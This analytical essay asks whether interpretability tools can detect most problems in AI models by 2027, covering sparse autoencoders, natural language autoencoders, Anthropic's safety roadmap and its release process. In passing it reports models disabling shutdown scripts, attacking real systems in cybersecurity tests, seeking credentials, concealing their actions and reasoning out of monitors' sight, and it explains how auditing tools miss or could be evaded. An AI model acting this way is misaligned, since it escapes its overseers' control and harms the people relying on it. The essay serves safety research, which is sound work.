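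Evaluation awareness does not always lead to good behaviour. In the experiments on Sonnet 4.5, the impression that a scenario was fake seemed to make the model behave better, but in a hacking exercise the same impression could make a real attack seem harmless.

Anthropic had already seen related failures in its models. Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials, but the cybersecurity incidents were more severe, according to noze. Earlier audits had thus detected this general kind of problem but had not prevented a worse instance of it. For the 2027 aim, it matters considerably whether such an audit counts as detecting the problem.

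AISI, an outside tester, reported a further incident that occurred while it was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic left this incident out of its assessment of the others and planned a separate assessment based on the transcripts. Any internal evidence could only help explain the incident after AISI had reported it.

Anthropic has also arranged for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents covered by Anthropic's own assessment. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are free to share confidential information. This should allow METR to check Anthropic's account of what the models did. It would also need access to the internal data or the models to check what the activations showed.

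## Why do some researchers doubt that the aim can be reached?

In most of the Claude audits, researchers used interpretability to explain behaviour that somebody had already noticed. The 2027 aim is more demanding because a reliable detector has to find problems that nobody has noticed. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is sceptical that such reliability is possible. In a personal post from 2025, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argues that no current line of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable ways to check a superintelligent system.

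Nanda wrote the post in response to Amodei's essay. He set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, which he had once believed. He then added a correction because, on a closer reading, Amodei doesn't explicitly claim this. He stands by the rest of the post, including its criticism of the more modest view that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards.

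### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Nanda accepts that a deceptive AI would probably find it much harder to fake its internal computations than its answers. But he objects that people who rely on this argument hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools miss some features and misread others, and nobody has the correct answers to check them against. He also suspects that models combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he can't be sure.

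He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't. Suppose auditors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive. Their tool detects 60 per cent of deceptive models and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of honest ones. An alarm increases the probability of deception to

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 57 per cent

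and a clean result reduces it to

0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5 per cent.

The alarm would justify a serious investigation, but few people would release a dangerous system based on the clean result. To get the probability down to 0.1 per cent, the tool would have to detect about 99.1 per cent of deceptive models. Auditors also can't make this calculation for a real model, because they don't know how often their tools detect deception that nobody planted.

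Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. That is a much higher standard than detecting "most" problems, so his argument doesn't show that the aim is out of reach. It counts mainly against the strong reading, on which interpretability itself has to find nearly all serious problems, including ones nobody has listed. On the weak reading, auditors can search for planted problems. Someone already knows what those problems are, so a search that wrongly finds nothing can be counted as a miss.

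He isn't very confident in his forecast either. A large number of AI systems doing research might find a breakthrough, or inspect every feature in a model one by one.

### Autoencoders on a practical task

Some of the evidence for Nanda's doubts comes from his own team. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by a jailbreak. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

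A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. This score is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The researchers found that autoencoders had a disadvantage on unfamiliar prompts. They had expected an advantage, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. No single feature could fit even the training prompts properly. Detectors that combined about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between single features and the probe.

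The researchers also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. It scored about 0.001 lower than a probe trained on the original activations when tested on the training prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had therefore lost some information about harmful intent, and the loss reduced the score most on unfamiliar prompts, which are the kind a monitor is most likely to get wrong.

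Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached similar conclusions from a wider range of datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong simple method for comparison. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both this study and DeepMind's, so the two aren't fully independent. Smith and colleagues also mention an exception, Anthropic researchers' finding that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse.

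DeepMind's comparison was also slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the researchers had used autoencoders to clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, since only the harmless examples contained questions. If the researchers hadn't noticed this, the linear probe might have learned to detect punctuation. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find such flaws with simpler methods.

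These results are fairly encouraging for the weak reading, because a linear probe also uses a model's internals and it detected a known problem almost perfectly. But a probe works only for a problem that somebody has already named, and the strong reading also covers problems that nobody has named. Nanda (2025) makes this distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He considers autoencoders "pretty great" for coming up with unexpected hypotheses about a model, but says they work less well than probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

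### DeepMind gives up on full reverse-engineering

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team would put less effort into autoencoders. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that the team had also stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would work on problems where it could measure its progress.

The team now starts with a goal that would help make very powerful AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. It then chooses a task on current models as a proxy for this goal and tries the simplest methods first. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a measurable result that confirms what they think they have learned.

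The team had spent much of 2024 trying to make autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately with fewer active features. Nanda says he learned little from the first half of that year, because nobody knew how accurate the autoencoders had to be to be useful. The remaining error also shows no sign of disappearing, and it isn't just noise, because larger autoencoders keep finding concepts that were previously part of it. Another obstacle is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one part. This can make it hard to tell what the disabled part did.

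One of the team's examples didn't require access to activations. While working through a series of maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. This looked like self-preservation, but the researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

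Interpretability did help in the team's other main example, an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested and its rate of misconduct rose from zero to about 8 per cent. Google DeepMind emphasises that the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and that the best method used the difference between a single pair of prompts. Its claim that the researchers had fixed the evaluation goes too far, because the rate varied with the direction that Anthropic suppressed. This makes it hard to interpret the 8 per cent as the model's true rate.

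Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, summarises Nanda's warning as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". According to Wiblin, Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

The change drew criticism. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that researchers who always ask how their work will be useful are less likely to make important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Another commenter, a long-standing sceptic, thought the disappointing results had been entirely foreseeable. DeepMind calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and accepts that it might succeed with more time. That may be a good reason to continue basic research, but it doesn't make the aim more likely to be reached by 2027.

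### Missing and misleading features

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so it is hard to measure how much an autoencoder misses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They packed 3,200 features into activations of 100 numbers each, with about 20 features active at a time, and trained four common types of autoencoder on them.

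In the more realistic version of the test, some features were far rarer than others. All four types accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, which would normally seem respectable. Yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the features they found were among the most frequent. The rarest features were active in only about one sample in 300,000, so leaving them out barely affects the average error that training tries to reduce.

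The features of a real model are unlikely to be random directions like these, so the percentages may not carry over, but the bias towards frequent features probably will. This bias matters less for a concept such as deception, which is common in ordinary text, than for a quirk of one model that hardly ever appears in the data. On the strong reading, an audit would have to find such quirks too.

An auditor can also misread a feature that does exist. Suppose a model has one feature for US states and another for Texas, with directions at right angles, and a sentence about Texas activates both at strength 1. If λ is 1, the sparsity penalty is 2. The autoencoder could instead learn a single direction for Texas, halfway between the two, which rebuilds the activations equally well at a strength of 1.41 and lowers the penalty to 1.41. The feature for US states then activates for Ohio but not for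 Texas. Researchers call this feature absorption. In the same way, a feature that an auditor has labelled "deception" might activate for most lies but not for the kind that matters.

Smith and colleagues thought Matryoshka autoencoders, a newer design, had made substantial progress on absorption. But they were among the three types of autoencoder that recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features in the artificial test.

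Autoencoders also give inconsistent results. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which the features an autoencoder found depended heavily on its settings and random starting weights. Two autoencoders trained on the same model may therefore give an auditor different lists of features, and a problem might show up in only one list. Training several autoencoders and comparing them would help, but it takes more computing power and can't reveal a feature that all of them miss.

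The standard ways of scoring autoencoders don't reliably expose these flaws. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions in which some components stayed at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, against 0.90 for the normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model. One restricted version could still turn each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees, so it could learn something, but the results suggest that a good score is poor evidence that the features are the ones the model uses.

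This is a serious obstacle to inferring from such scores that an audit would find unknown problems. It matters less on the weak reading, where the test is whether the auditors found the planted problem, because even a flawed list of features can lead them to it.

### Explanations that training doesn't correct

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't depend on a fixed list of features, but their descriptions often contain false details. Research from the autumn of 2026 traces this to how NLAs learn. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, substituting the description of a different activation increased the error of the rebuilt activation by 23.86 degrees, while using a fluent description with a falsified claim increased it by only 0.06 degrees.

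The reason is geometric. The rebuilt activation is already some distance from the real one, and the false claim shifts it almost at right angles to that gap. If the gap is 10 units long and the shift is 1 unit, the new gap is

√(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05

so the false claim costs very little, and training has very little reason to remove it. The study scored the descriptions with a surrogate, and the exact figures may differ for Claude's NLAs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related philosophical argument and considers what it means for safety checks.

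Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the usual training makes descriptions of activations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds unsupported details. On Claude models, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly constant during training, so this trend may depend on the model or on how researchers measure it. Lek and colleagues propose requiring descriptions to distinguish whole distributions of possible activations. On three families of open models, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

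Better training won't help an NLA report information that the model's activations don't contain. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they checked whether the NLA's description revealed if the square had caused the error. The NLA's performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and changes to its design didn't help. One possible explanation is that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. An auditor can get that information more directly by removing the square and asking again, which requires no access to the model's internals.

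This limitation affects explanation more than detection. An NLA might still alert an auditor to a problem, even if the auditor needs other methods to find its cause.

### A model that learns to hide

A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them, which is one of Nanda's reasons for doubt. Following Amodei's advice not to train a model on the tools' output would remove the most direct way for it to learn this.

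He also warns against consulting the tools too often, which can have the same effect. Suppose a tool raises an alarm and the developers change the training data in response. Each change has a 20 per cent chance of removing the problem and a 10 per cent chance of hiding it from the tool. If they keep making changes until the alarm stops, the problem will still be there in one case out of three. They could guard against this by reserving a second tool for the final audit, as long as the two tools have different blind spots.

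The worry is still mostly theoretical. Most white-box tools failed on the best-concealed models in AuditBench, but the models' makers had trained them not to confess, rather than to evade the tools. If future models learn to evade the tools, the aim will be harder to reach under the strong reading, because that reading covers whatever problems Anthropic's most capable models have. Under the weak reading, it would be harder to reach only if the agreed list included such models.

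### What imperfect tools can still do

Nanda still recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defence, each of which catches some of what the others miss. Probes for known dangers use little enough compute to run all the time, and an alarm can trigger a check that uses more, such as having another model read the written reasoning. This works only if the layers fail in different ways, and Nanda hopes that interpretability and behavioural tests will do so because they use different evidence.

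This reply works well for the weak reading, in which a problem counts as detected if auditors find it using interpretability alongside other methods. Accepting the reply means giving up much of the strong reading, in which interpretability itself must detect the problem.

The value of white-box tools also depends on how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Nanda currently thinks reading this reasoning is an easier way to improve safety. He expects models to need written reasoning for tasks at the limit of their ability, and a plan is hard to hide if the model has to write it down. But models can infer that people are probably monitoring their reasoning. Future models may also reason more in activations and less in words. DeepMind considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but thinks their design is still too uncertain for useful study. If written reasoning becomes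 less informative, a mediocre white-box tool may be better than the alternatives.

Some evidence suggests that this is already happening. According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader. Neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading, so someone reading the transcript would have had little reason to suspect it. Black-box tests can miss problems like this one and the unstated test awareness in Opus 4.6. However, Mossing works at Anthropic, and nobody can directly confirm what the model was thinking.

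Bazzani and Mossing also ran a test with known answers. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, so the activations contained knowledge that the model didn't use when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. An NLA may have less hidden knowledge to reveal in capable models, at least about such ordinary subjects.

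Even a correct reading of a model's internals might not persuade anyone. A commenter on Nanda's post doubted that evidence other than a model's behaviour would convince other people that the model was deceptive. Nanda suggests using interpretability to generate hypotheses and then checking them by other means, as Anthropic did when it traced Opus 4.6's Russian replies to faulty training data.

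## What has become of the aim and the team's plan since 2025?

Anthropic's interpretability team announced in December 2026 that it had changed its priorities, a year after Google DeepMind publicly described a similar change. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic is known to have repeated, changed or dropped the 2027 aim since April 2025. In that time, Anthropic set a separate written goal for interpretability, with a date and a stated level of confidence, and reported on the outcome.

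### What Amodei wrote in 2026

Amodei published at least three long essays on AI in 2026, starting in January with *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), on the risks of powerful AI. In 2025, he had argued that interpretability had to move faster because AI was like a bus that people can steer but not stop. By September 2026, his view had changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

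Interpretability is still part of Amodei's plan. He names it as one of four priorities for the extra time, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. The others are alignment, testing, and "operational excellence", which includes better monitoring and more secure test environments. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

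Slower AI progress would make the 2027 date less important. If very powerful AI arrived two years later, interpretability tools could also arrive two years later and still be in time. Amodei is asking for a slowdown, but thezvi quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build very powerful AI first.

### A dated goal for interpretability

The written goal was part of the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals that Anthropic keeps under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 under the heading "Upholding Claude's Constitution". The Constitution explains what kind of entity Anthropic wants Claude to be and what principles it hopes Claude will follow. The goal's full text is on Anthropic's archive page, *Previous goals* (2026).

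The goal had a target date of 1 October 2026 and included alignment assessments that would use both interpretability and other techniques. Anthropic said it would aim for interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It also promised to test its arguments about alignment thoroughly, probably by auditing models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

Anthropic was highly confident that it could achieve the other parts of the goal but only moderately confident about the interpretability parts. One reason was that applying interpretability to a new frontier model might take longer than the company had before the release. Anthropic revised the goal in July, but only to clarify when it would update the public Constitution.

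On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It had tested its alignment arguments on misaligned models, though "not as extensively as we had intended". It had also stopped routinely running a training-data check that was part of the same goal, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

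Anthropic did not say whether interpretability had provided a signal that behavioural methods lacked, or whether the work had been ready before each release. A system card can include interpretability results that only confirm what ordinary tests have already shown. I think Anthropic probably did meet this part of the goal, because a purely behavioural test could hardly have shown how much test awareness reportedly restrained deception in Opus 4.7.

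Anthropic gave much better evidence for another goal it reported on the same day. It had promised to build a method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. It compared its automated system with the participants on eight questions and three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. Anthropic marked this goal "completed" and the alignment goal "retired". A similar comparison for interpretability would have had auditors examine the same models with and without white-box tools. This is feasible, because AuditBench does it with versions of an open model.

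The public Roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment. Anthropic (2026) says it is considering which goals are most effective and will publish more about its thinking. For now it commits only to keeping the public Constitution up to date. It still lists systematic alignment audits among the goals it mostly expects to have achieved by the time its models can automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams. It considers models with that capability plausible as soon as early 2027.

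Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic retired the goal because it was a poor goal or a difficult one. The company says it tries to avoid making its goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute", and it did fall short on testing with misaligned models. Employees, the board and the trust that elects directors receive an unredacted version of the Roadmap, which may contain more explanation. But Anthropic publishes these goals partly because public commitments help many departments coordinate, and the public Roadmap no longer puts that pressure on interpretability.

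### How the two goals compare

Anthropic could meet either the Roadmap goal or the 2027 aim without meeting the other, because the first was about what interpretability adds to other methods and the second is about how much it detects. Suppose a model has 100 problems and behavioural tests find 60 of them. If interpretability finds only one serious problem among the other 40, it has produced a signal beyond behavioural methods but detected just 1 per cent of the total. If it finds the same 60 problems as the behavioural tests, it has detected most problems but added nothing.

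In practice the Roadmap goal is much easier to meet, since one good finding per audit might be enough. Anthropic had such a finding in 2025, several months before it set the goal, when it suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

The Roadmap goal is also easier to check than the 2027 aim. Checking the 2027 aim on a real model would require knowing how many problems the model has, and nobody knows that. For the Roadmap goal, anyone can read a system card and judge whether the interpretability evidence adds to the behavioural results, although they have to trust Anthropic's account of both. The word "meaningful" is vague, but readers can argue about whether it applies to a particular finding.

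Anthropic itself wrote the Roadmap goal, gathered the evidence and reported on the result. Amodei did not say who would judge whether the 2027 aim had been met. He has since acknowledged the general problem with companies reporting on themselves. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes him as saying of Anthropic's long system cards and Risk Reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

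His remedy is to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, with access similar to an employee's and freedom to publish their findings. Anthropic has committed to this, and its Roadmap includes a policy proposal on the subject, due 15 December 2026. thezvi calls it an excellent commitment but says the access so far falls short of an employee's, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. Such evaluators could in principle judge whether interpretability had found most of the known problems in a model. There is no known outside assessment of either goal.

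### The priorities update of December 2026

The team's new plan comes from Jack Lindsey, an author of the 2025 circuit tracing papers. His father, Brink Lindsey (2026), introduces him in an April podcast interview, *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, as the leader of Anthropic's "psych team", which investigates how language models think.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully, from their components up. Over the past year, the team has moved substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also begun to study models at levels of abstraction other than their smallest components.

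In its new work, the team mainly wants to monitor for misalignment that models don't put into words, find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and study how training generalises. Generalisation here means how learning from training examples affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. Understanding this better might let developers predict how a training run will change a model's alignment before they start it.

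One reason for the change is that Anthropic expects it to become harder to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show that models can do more reasoning without writing it down, but not that they use this ability to hide anything. The trend is probably real, because two competitors have reported it in their own products and neither has much reason to exaggerate it.

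Recent incidents, such as the attacks on real systems during cybersecurity tests, are another reason. Investigating them often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. He also wants the results to be clear enough for the public to follow.

Parts of the older programme continued during the year the priorities changed. In May 2026, Anthropic published a short study finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering it will change the model's behaviour. This is research on components and how they interact, but it could also help an auditor with thousands of suspicious features choose which to test first. The team's June collection included Anthropic research on sparse autoencoders. Both came out before the December update, so they don't show how much of this work will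 continue in 2027.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is a good example of the newer methods. It converts the activations at an intermediate layer into a list of words for the concepts the model is representing there, whether or not the model writes them. For instance, when Haiku worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas, it wrote only "Austin", but such a lens would ideally show "Texas" partway through.

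A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. For each activation in a layer, it shows how much a small increase would change each number the model computes later, including those that determine how likely each word is. The rates vary from text to text. In the Dallas sentence, strengthening "Texas" mainly promotes "Austin", but across many texts it presumably promotes the word "Texas" itself. The J-lens averages the Jacobians from many positions.

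A simplified version has only two activations and two possible words. Suppose that, on average, increasing the first activation by 1 adds 0.9 to the score for "Texas" and 0.1 to the score for "bread". Increasing the second adds 0.2 and 0.8. If the activations are (2, 1), the lens gives

Texas: 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.0

bread: 0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.0

and puts "Texas" at the top of its list.

The original J-lens gives every position the same weight, and some positions have very noisy rates. Suppose that at one position in ten, the second activation seems to add 10 to the score for "Texas" instead of 0.2. The average is then

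0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.18

If the activations are (0, 1), "bread" should rank first, with 0.8 against 0.2. With the noisy average, "Texas" ranks first, with 1.18 against 0.8, so the auditor reads a concept that isn't there.

In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version called the J++ lens, from a project in its fellowship programme. The researchers sort the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The researchers also filter out words that appear spuriously, and they use a different method of tracing effects back through the network, taken from another variant called the R-lens.

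In the researchers' own tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. They call this result preliminary and have released their code and lenses, so outsiders can check it on open models.

Even with these changes, the J++ lens is still a single table of numbers for each layer, so reading an activation takes one multiplication by that table. This could make the lens practical for monitoring transcripts too long for a natural language autoencoder. Unlike a probe, the lens also does not require anyone to name a concept beforehand.

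However, a list of words leaves more for the auditor to interpret. If the lens shows "test" and "delete" while a model edits a program, the model might suspect an evaluation and be planning to destroy evidence, or it might be removing an old software test. Some problems also have no obvious word, such as a habit of giving slightly worse advice to one group of users. The lens also reveals little about which components produced the concept, which the older programme would have tried to identify. This may not matter much for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm.

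### Does the change serve the aim or concede something?

One can read the new priorities as a better route to the 2027 aim. Amodei wants interpretability to detect problems, and a tool can do that without a complete account of the model. The timing fits reasonably well, since 6 to 18 months from the update is June 2027 to June 2028. Some of the work could be useful before the end of 2027, though hardly any of it by the stricter deadline of 1 January 2027.

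However, only the monitoring is detection in the ordinary sense. Research on root causes usually starts after somebody has noticed a problem, as it did with the cybersecurity incidents. It can help developers fix that problem and perhaps recognise similar ones later, but it doesn't directly increase the share of problems they find. Research on generalisation could prevent some problems, which would be more valuable than detecting them but is further from what Amodei described.

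The other reading is that the team no longer expects full understanding to come in time. In 2025, Amodei wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding the inner workings of AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. A team that expected this within a year or two would have less reason to turn to other work. However, the reasons Lindsey gives about monitoring and incidents concern urgent needs and would apply even if the older programme were going well.

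Anthropic's team may have changed course because its work wasn't going well enough. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the field became disillusioned in 2024 and 2025. Researchers found that a feature they had labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. They gave up hope of finding one true technique, even "actually understanding things", and the field only began to feel exciting again later. The article covers the whole field, so it doesn't establish the team's reasons, but the team had relied heavily on these methods.

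Both interpretations of the change seem right to me. It makes the team more likely to meet the weak reading of the aim, because auditors can use whatever tools work on an agreed list of problems. It is also a concession that full understanding won't arrive in time. This matters for the strong reading because a complete account of a model would have been the most convincing way to find problems that nobody had thought of. Monitors such as the J++ lens may find some of them, but they offer no comparable assurance about the rest.

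Some researchers think it is too early to give up on the older programme. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the programme is still making progress, and cites work on finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the model. The essay favours full understanding partly because knowing the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is really going on.

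In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers have misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons in large language models have one central concept each. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the units he counted have one main job. If he is right, researchers could study many neurons directly, without first separating them into features.

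thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but thinks that some of the excitement got out of hand. The 90 per cent is not directly comparable with the much lower figures that people had quoted before, and he doesn't expect interpretability to be solved soon. Even if the estimate is right, one million units would include about 100,000 without a single main job, and researchers would still have to work out how the other 900,000 act together.

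## Who decides on a release, and where does interpretability evidence enter?

Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research that can help safety work within months, and one obvious use for it is in deciding whether to release a model. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. The policy does not require them to wait for an interpretability result.

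### The formal path to approval

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The latest known version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Experts inside the company assess the risks and write a draft, then ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any model development or deployment plans that depend on it.

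The two officers then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate trust that can elect a majority of the board. Normally the board and the trust are only informed. They must approve the report if a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks other companies' models already pose, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers (Anthropic 2026, list of policy changes).

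Most releases come with a system card but no Risk Report. Anthropic must provide a separate risk analysis only if the new model is significantly more capable than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions, but the policy contains no procedure for writing or approving a system card. Anthropic publishes most of its white-box interpretability evidence, including the most detailed, in the alignment assessments in its system cards, even though these cards go through the fewest formal steps.

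Anthropic also uses new models internally before releasing them, and it reviews that use separately. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the August 2026 report, describes this review as much shorter, consisting mostly of discussions among key people and relying largely on evidence from older snapshots of the model. Interpretability probably contributes least at this stage, because researchers train sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for a particular model and may not have time to do this for the newest snapshot.

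### What the policy asks of interpretability

Interpretability comes up in one place in the policy, a table that pairs levels of AI capability with the precautions Anthropic plans to take. It appears under the level for automating AI research. A model would reach this level if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. At this level, Anthropic plans systematic alignment assessments, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability and adversarial red-teaming to test our auditing methods".

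In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this level. thezvi reports that an internal model, Model 2, could diagnose 62.8 per cent of a set of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. The company thought a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

The sentence about interpretability adds no new commitment. According to a footnote, the column of planned precautions only summarises commitments from other parts of the policy and related documents. The relevant document here is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which no longer has a dated goal for alignment.

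Another row of the table covers misaligned systems with extensive access to sensitive assets. For this row, Anthropic plans to describe in its Risk Reports its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that all leading developers make a strong argument that their systems won't carry out sabotage, probably including evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive. White-box results could be part of that evidence, but a developer could rely on good behaviour in tests instead.

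Earlier versions of the policy were stricter about what Anthropic had to achieve. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at acceptable levels. Models above a certain threshold for automating AI research would also have needed an "affirmative case", a written argument that Anthropic had identified the main risks from misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. This clause, quoted in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), required evidence on capabilities, alignment and safeguards but didn't specify a method. Anthropic could have made an affirmative case without white-box evidence, though such a case might have been hard to make convincing for a model that could recognise tests.

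Version 3.0 turned the strongest of these requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay highly capable models if necessary when it has a significant lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk. In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

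In 2025, Amodei expected Anthropic to carry out and formalise interpretability tests for its most capable models, such as those at AI Safety Level 4. The company has since stopped defining future safety levels by lists of required controls, which it found too rigid. Anthropic now regularly uses interpretability in its audits, which largely fulfils the first part of his expectation, but it has not made the tests a formal requirement. Amodei is, however, one of the two people who approve releases, and could ask for a white-box result at any time.

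### One finding on its way to a decision

The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how far one can trace a finding through this process. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model tried to cover up something they had done, and researchers found that features associated with concealment were active during those attempts.

| Step | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Researchers examine the activations from these episodes and find the concealment features | Documented |
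| Alignment assessment | Anthropic discusses its white-box work in the system card | Documented |
| Risk analysis | Anthropic mentions the cover-ups in its risk update and judges that they don't significantly raise the risk | Documented |
| Weighing the evidence | The concealment features influence that judgement | Inferred |
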